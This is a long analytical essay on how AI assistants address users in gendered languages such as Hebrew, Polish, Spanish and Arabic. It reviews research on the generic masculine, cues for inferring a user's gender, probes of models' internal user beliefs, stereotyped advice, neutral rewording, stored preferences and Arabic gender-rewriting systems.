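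The men's results deserve more attention than they get in the paper. Kricheli-Katz and Regev describe the effect on men as smaller than the effect on women, but in their figures men scored about six points lower when the instructions were feminine. They also note that Hebrew speakers hardly ever address men in the feminine, whereas women meet both forms in online surveys, so the men may have been surprised. Still, the maths results look more like a harm from addressing either sex in the wrong gender than a special harm from the masculine.

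On the empathy test, however, women did better with masculine instructions, as Kricheli-Katz and Regev had predicted. They think masculine address makes people more aware of gender stereotypes, which hurts women in maths and helps them in a task that people associate with women. The word task isn't stereotypically associated with either sex, so they explain that result with a more general stereotype of men as more competent. This account fits all three results, but it needs two kinds of stereotype, and most of the individual differences are close to the threshold of statistical significance. A developer can't conclude that feminine address improves women's performance on every task.

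Among assistants, a maths tutor comes closest to the conditions of the experiment. If a Hebrew-speaking tutor always uses the masculine *ptor* ("solve") instead of the feminine *pitri* when it sets a girl exercises, the experiment gives some reason to expect that she will try less hard. It gives much less reason to expect any effect when an assistant helps a woman change a flight. Participants also took one short test from an unseen examiner, which is unlike talking to an assistant every day.

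The results also don't transfer easily to Spanish. Spanish imperatives, such as *resuelve* ("solve"), don't show gender, so an assistant could set a whole exam without choosing a gender for the pupil. Kricheli-Katz and Regev also found signs that the effect was weaker among people who had moved to Israel later in life, although this result wasn't significant at the 5 per cent level either. If the effect depends on how sensitive a reader is to gendered endings, it may well vary between languages too.

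The academy and the Israeli researchers disagree about the wider effects of grammar. The academy says that equality between men and women doesn't depend on how a language handles the generic masculine. Its evidence is that people in Switzerland speak both French and Italian, which differ over which masculines include women, and that this makes no difference to equality there. Kricheli-Katz and Regev compare 59 countries in the 2015 round of PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Boys led girls in maths by 6.15 points in countries with gendered languages and by 1.90 points elsewhere. The difference between those gaps is tiny on a scale where a standard deviation is 100 points, and Kricheli-Katz and Regev acknowledge that the countries differ in much besides grammar. Neither comparison helps much in deciding how an assistant should address one user.

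### Singular and plural

A larger test came from a change to a real exam, Israel's university entrance exam, which used to give its instructions in the masculine singular, such as *ktov*. In December 2009 the institute that runs it switched to the masculine plural, *kitvu*, which Hebrew speakers also use for mixed groups. Cohen, Karelitz and colleagues (2023) studied what happened to the scores in *Gender-Neutral Language and Gender Disparities*. Both forms are masculine, so the study compares two ways of addressing everyone in the masculine.

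Everyone's maths results improved over the period, so Cohen and colleagues could not simply compare scores from before and after 2009. Instead, they looked at sections that the institute had used both before and after the change, with the same questions. Within each section, only some questions had addressed the test taker in the masculine singular. The researchers compared women's results on those questions with their results on questions that had no gendered address. They then measured how that difference changed after the switch, and whether it changed more for women than for men. The maths analysis covered 45,082 first-time test takers.

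After the switch, women's success on the affected maths questions rose by 1.5 percentage points relative to the other questions. Men's results did not change, nor did anyone's on verbal questions. The gap between men and women in maths was about eight points, so Cohen and colleagues describe the improvement as closing a fifth of it. But it applies only to the questions whose wording changed, and there were on average two of those per section. An extra 1.5 points on two questions is worth 0.03 of a correct answer. (The method would miss any benefit that spread to the whole exam, so the true effect could be larger.)

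The result is also less certain than one might expect with 45,082 participants, because few questions were affected. As a check, Cohen and colleagues picked two questions at random, treated them as if their wording had changed, and repeated this 1,000 times. They report finding an effect above 1.5 points in less than 10 per cent of cases, which makes a coincidence unlikely but is not strong evidence.

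The results on some of the questions support their explanation. Those questions used *alekha* ("you must" to a man), which looks the same in writing as *alayikh* ("you must" to a woman), so women could already read them as feminine. Switching to the plural made no clear difference to how women did on them.

Kricheli-Katz and Regev also tested the plural in a 2021 Hebrew-language article, *Does the Hebrew Language Fail Women?* Of all the forms of address in their five experiments, the masculine plural produced the best results for women, and it did not worsen men's results.

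These findings partly agree with the Spanish academy, which says that the masculine is unmarked in many contexts, "especially when associated with the plural". Hebrew speakers treat the masculine plural as unmarked even more than Spanish speakers do. Cohen and colleagues note that colloquial Hebrew hardly uses the feminine plural. Levon (2012) describes a sentence about women with masculine plural verbs as anecdotally more common than the version with feminine ones. He also quotes the Academy of the Hebrew Language, which traces the use of masculine forms for women in the future and the imperative back to the end of the biblical period. For most speakers, a nominally masculine plural such as *kitvu* no longer contrasts with a feminine form in use, while the singular *ktov* still contrasts with *kitvi*, which women hear every day.

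The generic masculine therefore has better support when an assistant addresses a group, such as in an email it drafts to a whole class. A plural instruction is also natural in an exam, which has thousands of readers. In a conversation with one person, the plural *kitvu* can sound as if the assistant is addressing several people.

### Women who use the masculine themselves

Some women use the masculine when talking about their own lives, which they would presumably avoid if it always excluded women. In the article *Masculine Talk* (2007), the anthropologist Amalia Sa'ar described Hebrew- and Arabic-speaking women in Israel doing this subconsciously. A Hebrew-speaking mother describing her own mornings might say *ata kam be-shesh*, "you get up at six", with a masculine pronoun and verb, though she means herself.

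A supporter of the generic masculine can take this as evidence that the form is neutral for these speakers, since they apply it to themselves without noticing. A critic can answer that they have learned to treat a man as the typical person so thoroughly that they do it even when the experience is their own. The habit fits both accounts. It also fits the exam results, because a form that women use without thinking could still affect how hard they try.

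But the "you" in *ata kam be-shesh* means people in general, so it is closer to the academy's "any detainee" than to *ata mukhan?* said to one woman. A woman who talks this way has not asked anyone to call her *ata*, and she might well object if a colleague did. An assistant that treats her masculine verbs as evidence of her gender could mistake her for a man.

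## The case for working out the user's gender

People who speak Polish, Hebrew or Spanish normally choose gendered forms to suit the person in front of them. A Polish waiter who sees a woman at the table asks *Czy jest pani gotowa?* ("Are you ready, madam?") without thinking of it as a guess. An assistant that did the same could write the most natural sentence each time, without using slashed forms, rewording to avoid gender, or addressing women with masculine endings.

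The case is strongest when the user has already indicated their gender. Someone who writes *byłam zmęczona* ("I was tired") has used the feminine form of both words. A person replying would write *byłaś zmęczona* ("you were tired"), so an assistant that keeps avoiding gendered forms for another twenty messages may seem inattentive.

Many messages don't grammatically mark the user's gender. *The Arabic Parallel Gender Corpus 2.0* (2021) labels the "I" and the "you" of each sentence separately as masculine, feminine, ambiguous or absent. *Anā saʿīda jiddan* ("I am very happy") has a feminine "I". In *uḥibbuki yā ṣadīqatī* ("I love you, my friend"), the friend is a woman, but the speaker could be of any gender. An assistant matching the user's gender will often have to rely on weaker cues.

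### The cues, from strongest to weakest

| Cue | Example | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | "I'm a woman" | The user is playing a role or quoting someone |
| User's own agreement forms | *byłam zmęczona* | The words are someone else's, or a woman uses masculine forms of herself |
| Stored memory | a saved note that the user is a mother | Several people share the account, or the note records an earlier guess |
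| First name | Katarzyna | Both men and women have the name, or the account belongs to someone else |
| Voice | a low voice | The voice doesn't match the speaker's gender, or the model follows the topic instead |
| Profession | nurse | Some nurses are men |
| Topic | a question about dresses | Anyone can ask about anything |
| Writing style | "maybe", "don't you think?" | Men and women overlap heavily in how they write |

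A user's explicit statement of their gender comes first because people are the authority on their own gender, and because it works in every language. A model can still represent the user's gender wrongly afterwards. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) uses 14,000 simulated conversations built from templates. In some of them, the user stated a gender and then asked about hobbies, drinks or character traits that people associate with a different one. Measurements of the internal state of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, then pointed to the wrong gender up to 38.6 per cent of the time.

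The gendered endings users apply to themselves are nearly as good evidence, since grammar requires them and people seldom get their own gender wrong. A feminine ending is better evidence than a masculine one, because some women use masculine forms for themselves and men rarely use feminine ones. The assistant also has to check whom a form describes. A user who asks in Hebrew *at yekhola la'azor li?* ("can you help me?") is addressing the assistant as feminine, which doesn't reveal the user's own gender. A feminine Hindi ending isn't evidence about the user either when it agrees with a noun such as *kitāb* ("book").

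A stored memory is only as reliable as the cue that produced it. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI study, shows ChatGPT saving a user's name for later chats, both when the user states it and when a message merely implies it. If software infers something about a user from the topic of a conversation, it shouldn't later treat that inference as something the user said.

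Eloundou and colleagues also point out that nobody can reliably infer demographic attributes from names. This matters more in some languages than in others. Katarzyna is almost certainly a woman, but Andrea is usually a man in Italy and a woman in Germany, and the Hebrew names Tal and Gal are given to both sexes.

Human listeners rely heavily on voice to judge a speaker's gender, and some software uses it too. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) examined systems that translate English speech into three Romance languages and have to choose, for example, between the Italian *cresciuto* (masculine) and *cresciuta* (feminine) for "grew". The systems often linked the word "I" to the speaker's voice, mainly to its resonances and less to its pitch. However, *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) found that systems that retain little information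 about the speaker's gender default to the masculine.

General speech models are less dependable. *Voice or Stereotype?* (Liu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including models from OpenAI and Google, with 180 recordings in English, Spanish and Mandarin. Male and female synthetic voices read first-person passages on stereotypically masculine, feminine or neutral subjects. The passages contained no gendered words about the speaker, even in Spanish. When asked for the speaker's gender in one word, every model gave answers that shifted with the subject. The worst model was wrong in 2 per cent of cases when voice and subject matched, and in 90 per cent when they clashed. The researchers selected the most stereotyped passages, so ordinary speech would probably cause fewer errors, but those errors would affect people who don't fit the stereotype.

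In *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026) got better results when they gave eight speech models a list of possible answers. On average, the models recognised 95.2 per cent of female voices and 83.2 per cent of male ones. But when the researchers told them to choose the product or health answer that suited the speaker's voice, their accuracy for male speakers was 51.1 per cent on products and 31.9 per cent on health. Guessing between the two options would score 50 per cent. The models scored about the same with only a transcript. Both studies used synthetic voices, and a real person's voice may not match their gender.

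Profession, topic and writing style should rank last as evidence of a user's gender because they reflect patterns across groups. They can make one gender more likely, but a woman who asks about curtains hasn't told the assistant her gender.

### Words that belong to someone else

Users often paste text they did not write. A man might paste a message from his wife that contains *jestem zmęczona* ("I'm tired") and ask how to answer it. If the assistant treats every first-person ending as the user's, it will address him in the feminine for the rest of the conversation.

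The assistant has to keep track of the gender of the user, the writer of any pasted text, and the "I" in anything it drafts. If a man asks it to write an apology from his sister, the apology needs feminine endings and the covering note to him needs masculine ones. A sensible rule for working out the user's gender is to count only the gendered forms in the user's own request. This will miss some good evidence. For instance, if someone pastes a job application and says "correct my letter", the forms in the letter also show the user's gender, though they wouldn't if the request were "correct this letter", which leaves open whose it is.

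### How a model comes to hold a guess

An assistant can learn to guess a user's gender without being programmed to. Men and women differ somewhat in what they write about and how they write, so information about the writer's gender can help a model predict the next word. The model turns the text of a conversation into long lists of numbers, called activations, which can carry this information even if it never appears in a reply.

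Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, showed how to read and change this internal picture of the user. They generated 2,400 conversations with invented male and female users and fed them to Llama 2, an open model. After the user's last message they added "I think the gender of this user is", recorded the model's activations, and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the gender from them. The best probe was right for 94 per cent of conversations not used to train it. When the researchers added a pattern of numbers to the activations to push the model towards "male" or "female", its answers to questions such as how to style one's hair changed accordingly in 93 per cent of tests.

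They then built a display that showed users the model's current guess and let them correct it. Nineteen people tried it. The model's guesses about age, gender and education were right on average 70.4 per cent of the time for men and 58.6 per cent for women. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses because the model had classified him as a woman, though he had not mentioned his gender.

Neplenbroek and colleagues noticed that Chen and colleagues' invented users conveyed their gender largely through stereotypes, so the probes couldn't separate what a user had stated from what the subject suggested. In Neplenbroek and colleagues' own conversations, stereotyped subjects shifted the models' internal representation of the user's gender even when the user had stated nothing. Yet when the simulated user asked "What is my gender?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 per cent of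 answers, so a developer can't find out whether an assistant is guessing by asking it.

In the same study, steering a model back to the user's stated gender worked well. Steering it towards "no information" mostly failed, and its answers to indirect questions, such as requests for a story about the user, mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. It may be easier to give a model the right belief about a user than to keep it from holding any belief.

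More recent work suggests treating early probe results with caution. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that openly stated facts about the user, covering 13 attributes including gender. The probes scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts, where 1 is perfect, but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. Their alternative method, which learns from the model's own multiple-choice answers about its user, scored about 0.7 on natural conversations. These scores measure how well a probe recovers the model's beliefs about the user, which may be wrong. Attempts to change one belief in Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 78 per cent of the time, but other beliefs also changed 37 per cent of the time, so correcting the model's belief about a user's gender this way might also alter its belief about, for example, their education.

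Gendered grammar has the advantage of showing users what gender the assistant has assumed. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of models that infer users' characteristics from a single question, warns of hidden profiles that users cannot inspect or correct. An English-speaking user may never learn that the assistant has taken him for a woman, but a Polish user can object as soon as he reads the feminine *gotowa* ("ready").

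### What else changes with the guess

A guess about the user's gender could do more harm than a wrong ending, because it might also affect the advice. Gal Oestreicher-Singer and two colleagues at Tel Aviv University collected 2,400 ChatGPT replies to English requests for investment advice that differed only in the user's profession and salary. They paired jobs with similar pay, such as preschool teacher and construction worker. As Oestreicher-Singer explained in CTech's *The researcher who proved ChatGPT is sexist*, ChatGPT suggested alternative investments, which people consider riskier, to 44 per cent of users in typically male jobs and 20 per cent of those in typically female ones. Users in typically female jobs also got simpler language and blunter instructions, such as "invest" instead of "consider investing".

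The study varied users' jobs, although the interview presents the difference in advice as a response to gender. A model might advise a teacher and a builder differently because of their pensions or job security, or because it associates teachers with less knowledge of finance. The researchers surveyed men and women beforehand and found no significant difference in the investments they preferred, so real preferences would be a poor justification for the gap. Testing the same teacher with different stated genders would show how much of the gap comes from gender itself.

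*It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) studied writing style by having GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two ways. One version added features that earlier research associates with women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely", and the other removed them. Across four models, the first version tended to produce plainer and less formal documents, though not in every comparison. The differences were modest. GPT-4's emails and job applications, for instance, were less than half a US school grade simpler.

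Van Koevering and Field's own results give reasons to doubt their suggestion that models may treat style as a stand-in for gender. Asking the model to sign off with a typical man's or woman's name had virtually no effect on the documents, and inside the one model they examined, style and the gender of the name appeared largely separate. The models may just answer tentative requests in a more relaxed way, whoever makes them. Raters also found the tentative versions less realistic than the direct ones, scoring them 3.35 out of 5 against 4.33. Whatever the cause, women who do write tentatively still get the plainer letter.

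Names had little effect in OpenAI's study too. Eloundou and colleagues had six models answer the same first message for users with typically male or female names. The replies did not differ significantly in quality, and fewer than 0.1 per cent of pairs of replies to random English prompts showed harmful gender stereotypes. Such stereotypes were most common in story-writing, where the rate for the oldest model exceeded 2 per cent.

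None of these studies used the most important cue in a gendered language, the user's own endings. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to false statements, tested this cue as a side check. It used masculine and feminine versions of its Hindi prompts, with changes such as *kartā* to *kartī* ("do"), and of the German prompts in which the user was a professor (*Professor* or *Professorin*). Across seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the results for the two versions were "very similar or the same". This is the most reassuring finding for a developer who wants the assistant to notice endings. But the study counted only phrases that corrected, praised or confirmed the user's statement, so it could have missed other differences, such as different investment recommendations for men and women.

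Other evidence suggests that stating the speaker's gender has some effect. When Ambilduke and colleagues gave speech models the speaker's gender in writing, the models became much better at choosing the right gendered answer on request. In a separate test where gender was irrelevant, they also chose stereotyped continuations more often, by 4.7 percentage points for female speakers and 3.4 for male speakers.

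Telling the model to disregard gender except in grammatical endings may not prevent stereotyping. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) studied film recommendations after conversations that hinted at a user's gender, race or age. An instruction to ignore demographics occasionally made the recommendations more stereotyped. Removing the signal for the relevant attribute from the model's activations worked as well as the instruction or better, but only for some models and attributes.

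A developer could instead generate the answer first and adjust its gendered endings afterwards. Alhafni and colleagues used their Arabic rewriting system this way to adapt the output of a commercial translation program to each user's grammatical gender. An assistant could pass its finished reply through a similar step that is given the user's gender and allowed to change only the gender agreement. The model that writes the advice would still receive the gendered endings in the user's own messages, but it wouldn't need a label such as "female".

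### Guess, reword or ask

Whether to guess depends on how likely the guess is to be right and how much a wrong one matters. Suppose that each neutral rewording costs *a*, in effort or stiffness, that each wrong gender costs *m*, and that a right one costs nothing. If the assistant is right with probability *p*, a guess costs (1 − *p*) × *m* on average. Guessing therefore beats neutral wording only when (1 − *p*) × *m* is less than *a*, or

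*p* > 1 − *a*/*m*.

With *a* = 1 and *m* = 10, the assistant should guess only when it is more than 90 per cent sure. If a mistake is 20 times as bad as a rewording, the threshold rises to 95 per cent, and if it is only five times as bad, the threshold falls to 80 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how bad a mistake or a rewording is.

If the assistant needs 90 per cent confidence before gendering a user, the gendered endings users apply to themselves should normally be enough, and so should a name like Katarzyna on a personal account. Profession, topic and style should nearly always be too weak. If half the users are women, addressing everyone in the masculine is wrong about half the time, which gives an expected penalty of 5 per sentence, compared with 1 for rewording. A defender of the generic masculine would reply that *m*, the penalty for a wrong guess,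 is far below 10 for users who hear the masculine as neutral.

How confident a model can be when it judges a user's gender by voice depends on which judgement it makes, as well as on its overall accuracy. Suppose a model has the average recognition rates that Ambilduke and colleagues report, and hears equal numbers of men and women. It would be right about 95 per cent of the time when it judges a voice to be male, but only about 85 per cent of the time when it judges one to be female, because it mistakes more men for women than the reverse. Only its "male" judgements would therefore pass the threshold.

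A right guess may also do some harm. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users 215 inferences that a model had drawn about them from their own chats. Most reacted with curiosity. They felt uncomfortable mainly when an inference misrepresented them, but sometimes also when it was correct and they would rather the system didn't know. If a right guess does harm *r*, the threshold becomes (*m* − *a*)/(*m* − *r*). With *r* = 0.5 it rises from 90 to about 95 per cent, and once *r* reaches *a*, guessing is never worthwhile. An ending that copies the user's own *byłam* probably does no harm of this kind, but one that reveals a guess from a voice or a shopping list might.

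The assistant can also ask. In Polish, the question *Jakich form mam używać?* ("Which forms should I use?") doesn't mark gender. Suppose that asking carries a one-time penalty of 5, that the user's answer settles the matter, and that nobody corrects a wrong guess. The table compares total penalties as the number of sentences that would mark the user's gender grows, with *a* = 1 and *m* = 10 as before.

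| Sentences | Neutral wording | Guess, 70% sure | Guess, 95% sure | Guess, 99% sure | Ask once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 60 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 300 | 50 | 10 | 5 |

Asking the user's gender becomes better than neutral wording after five such sentences, better than a guess with a 95 per cent chance of being right after ten, and better than one with a 99 per cent chance after fifty. Asking makes sense at the start of a month of language lessons, especially if the assistant can store the answer, but not before answering a question about cooking rice.

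If every user corrected the first mistake and the assistant never repeated it, even a guess with a 70 per cent chance of being right would carry a total penalty of only 3, less than asking. But many users won't correct it, and those who do must explain their gender to a machine that has just got it wrong. A participant in Chen and colleagues' study said that a wrong guess could hurt a man whose friends already tease him for seeming feminine.

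The calculation also averages over users, but the mistakes fall repeatedly on the same people. If nine in ten nurses are women, an assistant that addresses every nurse in the feminine is right 90 per cent of the time but wrong every time it addresses a male nurse. A developer who thinks the tenth mistake hurts more than the first should set *m* higher for cues like profession, which cause mistakes for the same people in every conversation.

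## The case for neutral address until the user says

An assistant can avoid calling a male nurse *gotowa*, the feminine form of "ready" in Polish, by not marking his gender until he shows which forms he uses. Once he writes *byłem zmęczony* ("I was tired", with masculine endings) or says he prefers masculine forms, the assistant uses them from then on.

The main argument for waiting is that the user knows which gender to use and the assistant can only guess. Even Alhafni and colleagues, who build software to gender sentences correctly, write that a system without information about its users should produce either a neutral form or all the gendered ones.

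An assistant often needs neutral address only briefly before the user reveals their gender. In *Gender and translations*, a thread that ran until 2017 on the forum of the discussion software Discourse, icaria36 complained that the software's translated versions treated women as men. A fluent Hebrew speaker replied that Hebrew users reveal their gender with their first question. A woman who needs help writes *ani tsrikha ezra*, and a man writes *ani tsarikh ezra*.

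How much the assistant has to reword in the meantime depends on the language and the kind of text. Linguists labelled 5,000 Arabic subtitle sentences for *The Shared Task on Gender Rewriting* (Alhafni, Habash and colleagues, 2022), all with English versions that contained a word such as "I" or "you". In 56.4 per cent, no word showed the speaker's or the listener's gender. Another 37 per cent showed only the listener's gender and 5.3 per cent only the speaker's, so an assistant has to reword much more often to avoid gendering the user than to avoid gendering itself. But film characters often give orders and ask questions, so explanatory prose would probably need less rewording.

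### Rewording "you"

Spanish and informal Polish use the same imperative for every gender, such as *escribe* and *napisz* ("write"). Hebrew and Arabic imperatives mark gender, and so do many questions and statements about the user in all four languages. The table gives neutral versions of some sentences an assistant often needs.

| Meaning | Language | Masculine/feminine | Neutral rewording | Word for word |
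|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the password | Hebrew | *hazen/hazini sisma* | *na lehazin sisma* | please to-enter password |
| Enter the password | Arabic | *adkhil/adkhilī kalimat al-murūr* | *yurjā idkhāl kalimat al-murūr* | is-requested entering the-password |
| Enter the password | Polish, polite | *niech pan/pani wpisze hasło* | *proszę wpisać hasło* | ask-I to-enter password |
| Are you ready? | Hebrew | *ata mukhan/at mukhana?* | *natḥil?* | shall-we-start? |
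| Are you ready? | Arabic | *hal anta mustaʿidd/anti mustaʿidda?* | *hal nabdaʾ?* | whether start-we? |
| Are you ready? | Polish, polite | *czy jest pan gotowy/pani gotowa?* | *czy możemy zaczynać?* | whether can-we start? |
| Did you save the file? | Polish, informal | *zapisałeś/zapisałaś plik?* | *czy plik jest zapisany?* | whether file is saved? |
| Welcome | Spanish | *bienvenido/bienvenida* | *te damos la bienvenida* | to-you give-we the welcome |
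| Are you sure you want to delete it? | Spanish | *¿estás seguro/segura de que quieres borrarlo?* | *¿seguro que quieres borrarlo?* | surely that want-you to-delete-it? |

**Infinitives** can replace commands. In Polish, *proszę* with an infinitive is everyday polite speech, but the bare infinitive *wpisać hasło* sounds like a notice on a wall. Hebrew *na lehazin* is also typical of forms and signs. When someone in the Discourse thread suggested infinitives for Hebrew buttons, the reply was that they more or less work but don't feel right. Arabic has no infinitive, so writers use a verbal noun such as *idkhāl*, "entering". None of these can express that the user has already done something.

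**Nouns** can replace verbs and adjectives in statements too. Google's Android developer guide *Personalize your app's UI with grammatical gender* replaces the French *Vous êtes abonné à…* or *abonnée à…* ("you are subscribed to…") with *Abonnement à… activé* ("subscription to… enabled"). This works well in a notification, but a conversation made of such phrases reads like a status log. A noun may also fit badly. Discourse's Hebrew "reply" button used one meaning roughly "reaction", which the Hebrew speaker in the thread found odd.

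**Polite or plural address** helps in Russian, where polite *vy* takes plural verbs that show no gender. It doesn't help in Spanish, because *usted* ("you", polite) still needs *listo* or *lista* for "ready". In Polish it makes things worse, because *pan* and *pani* mark the user's gender even in the present tense, where the informal *czy chcesz zacząć?* ("do you want to start?") would show none. *Państwo* ("ladies and gentlemen") covers a mixed group, and *Szanowni Państwo* is the standard opening of a letter to an unknown reader, but one person repeatedly called *państwo* may feel addressed as a group. A bank's assistant therefore has to leave "you" out, as in *proszę wpisać hasło* ("please enter the password"), or use the informal form and risk seeming too familiar. The Hebrew and Arabic plurals, which Discourse's translators used as a workaround, can also make a single reader feel like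 part of a crowd.

**Double forms** are the easiest to write. In *Gender and translations*, an Italian forum administrator describes changing the welcome message from *unito* and *benvenuto* ("joined" and "welcome", both masculine) to *unito/a* and *benvenuto/a*. The Hebrew speaker thought such forms fine for an anonymous visitor but odd for someone who has logged in, and an assistant that has been talking to the user for an hour is in a similar position. A sentence can also need more than one slash, as in the Polish *Czy jest pan/pani gotowy/gotowa?*, and a voice assistant can't read these forms aloud smoothly. Both forms are wrong for users who are neither male nor female.

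A text assistant can also use Hebrew and Arabic words whose masculine and feminine forms look the same without vowel signs. In Hebrew, "do you have a question?" is *yesh lekha she'ela?* to a man and *yesh lakh she'ela?* to a woman, but the spelling is identical. The same is true of the Arabic *ladayka* and *ladayki*, "you have". A product with a voice mode needs wording that also sounds neutral, such as Hebrew *yesh she'elot?*, "are there questions?"

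### Settings that remember the answer

Multilingual software has dealt with this problem for years, usually by letting users choose a form of address once and storing their choice. MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, added this setting in version 1.15. According to *Gender*, a guide for its volunteer translators, the options are male, female and unknown, and every account starts as unknown.

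Translators can then write up to three versions of a message. In French, the warning "You cannot block other users while you are blocked" ends in *bloqué*, *bloquée* or, for a user with no gender setting, *bloqué(e)*. If a translator supplies only two versions, users with no setting get the first, which is masculine. The guide's Polish example has only two, *usunął* and *usunęła* ("deleted"), so if a woman who has not set her gender deletes a page, the log describes her with a masculine verb. The guide advises translators to always write the third version, since most users will not have chosen a gender.

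An assistant can end up with the same masculine default without anyone programming it. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, checked by hand how four models translated 100 English sentences into Egyptian Arabic. Where the English left gender open, three of the models defaulted to the masculine, while a version of Cohere's Command R often used the feminine. They suggest that this may be an implicit way of reducing bias, but they give no counts. Using a feminine form without evidence is also still an assumption about gender. Leaving the user's gender blank doesn't produce neutral address, so a developer who wants it has to ask for it and give examples.

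A blank setting can also mean either that the user wants neutral language or that they never saw the option. *Separate explicit neutral grammatical gender from unspecified*, a request to MediaWiki's developers on Wikimedia Phabricator, points out that the software can't distinguish the two. Android stores them as separate values, "neutral" and "not specified", according to Google's developer documentation. An assistant needs the same distinction because it might reasonably ask users who have never chosen, but doesn't need to ask those who have already chosen neutral forms.

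Apple lets users choose a term of address, and Slator's *Apple is Improving the Grammar in Multilingual Apps* describes the iPhone greeting them accordingly in languages that mark gender. Apple's *TermOfAddress* offers developers feminine, masculine and neutral terms, and lets them define custom pronouns for a particular language, such as the English *xey*, *xem* and *xeir*. An app can use these to tell other people that "Xey liked your post", but they don't supply a Polish verb ending for "you liked". Apple also warns that not every term exists in every language.

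In the Discourse thread, the Hebrew speaker proposed a policy that combines these ideas. The default translation would always be neutral. Languages such as Hebrew and Arabic could add masculine and feminine versions only for messages that sound bad in neutral form, and users of those languages would get an optional, private preference. Others worried about the cost, and one participant didn't want to pay for the engineering until large customers were begging for it. That worry applies much less to an assistant, which writes each sentence as needed and doesn't need a translator to prepare three versions.

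### Arabic gender rewriting

Once a user has chosen, the software has to use the right form every time. In 2022 this was still a research problem in Arabic. To solve it, Alhafni, Habash and Bouamor built a system that rewrites a sentence to match the genders of its speaker and listener. A woman greeting a group of women might say *saʿīda ḥaqqan bi-maʿrifatikunna yā sayyidāt*, "really glad to know you, ladies". A man greeting men would say *saʿīd ḥaqqan bi-maʿrifatikum yā sāda*. The word for "glad" changes with the speaker's gender, and the words for "knowing you" and "ladies" change with the listeners' gender.

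The system works in three steps:

1. A classifier labels each word according to whose gender it shows, if anyone's.
2. For each word that clashes with the requested genders, the system looks up a counterpart in a table built from its training data. If the table has none, it tries a rule-based generator of Arabic word forms, and then a neural network that spells out the new word letter by letter.
3. A language model ranks the resulting sentences and picks the most natural one.

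Alhafni and colleagues first trained the system on 57,603 of their subtitle sentences. For the final version they added 800,000 more, which the earlier version had rewritten automatically, and they tested it on another 16,076. Its precision *P*, the share of its changes that were correct, was 88.86 per cent. Its recall *R*, the share of the necessary changes that it made, was 86.69 per cent. They combined the two in a score that gives precision more weight:

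*F*₀.₅ = 1.25 × *P* × *R* / (0.25 × *P* + *R*) = 88.42

The system made more errors when the listener was a woman. On a separate development set, it made errors in 1,475 of 26,588 rewritten sentences, 928 for a feminine listener and 547 for a masculine one. About two thirds of the errors came from the first step, when the classifier mislabelled a word.

Rewriting still helped women most, because the translations it started from favoured men. Alhafni and colleagues ran Google Translate's Arabic through the rewriting system and scored the results against human references using BLEU, a measure of overlap. The score rose from 10.96 to 13.23 for a woman speaking to a woman, but only from 13.59 to 13.71 for a man speaking to a man.

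Later that year, five teams tried to beat the existing system in the shared task, a public competition on the 5,000 newly labelled sentences. The winner scored 75.42, while the existing system scored 87.78 on the same data. Much of the gap was due to punctuation. When the organisers ignored it, the best team reached 87.04 and the existing system 87.65. The research also led to a web tool, *The User-Aware Arabic Gender Rewriter* (2022). People enter an Arabic or English sentence, choose the two genders and get the matching Arabic with its gendered words highlighted.

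General-purpose language models have since made a dedicated rewriter largely unnecessary, because a developer can state the two genders in the prompt. El Mekki, Magdy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alexandria* with conversations translated into the dialects of 13 Arab countries, each turn labelled with the genders of its speaker and listener. Native speakers judged the output of six models and usually found the gender right in more than 90 per cent of cases. The models were much worse at sounding local, and some averaged about 2 out of 5 for fluency in a dialect.

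The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, since one system edited standard Arabic and the others translated into dialect. Accuracy above 90 per cent may also be less reassuring than it sounds. If an assistant got the user's gender wrong in 5 per cent of the replies that mark it, a woman who used it daily would still see a masculine form in one of every twenty such replies on average, even after telling it which forms she wanted.

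### How and when to ask

Many people dislike software that asks about gender. One participant in the Discourse thread argued that the question would offend more new members than a masculine form does, and said that fewer than 5 per cent of users on that forum had filled in any profile information. Others found the request normal. The Hebrew speaker posted the sign-up page of Tapuz, supposedly Israel's largest forum, where the gender field was compulsory. Such a field seems useless to English speakers because the wording of buttons in English doesn't depend on the user's gender, as it does in Hebrew.

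An assistant can make the question less intrusive by asking about language instead of identity. As icaria36 put it, software doesn't need to know "what is your gender". MediaWiki's question, "How do you prefer to be described?", is easier to answer and closer to how the software will use the information. A man who prefers neutral forms, or a woman who likes the masculine, can answer without explaining anything.

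The question itself has to be neutral. In Arabic, "do you prefer" is *tufaḍḍil* to a man and *tufaḍḍilīn* to a woman, so an assistant that uses either form has already guessed the user's gender. *Mā ṣīghat al-mukhāṭaba al-mufaḍḍala?* ("What is the preferred form of address?") avoids this. In Spanish, *¿Prefieres que use el masculino, el femenino o formas neutras?* ("Do you prefer that I use the masculine, the feminine or neutral forms?") does not mark the user's gender and includes neutral forms as a third option.

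The best time to ask is when the user can see why it matters. If someone requests a job application in Polish, "I worked" will be *pracowałem* or *pracowałam*, and the wrong ending would embarrass the applicant, so asking which form to use is as natural as asking for dates of employment. The start of a long coaching conversation is also a good time, because the previous section found that asking is better than guessing or rewording when many gendered sentences lie ahead. If the user ignores the question, the assistant should keep using neutral forms and not ask again.

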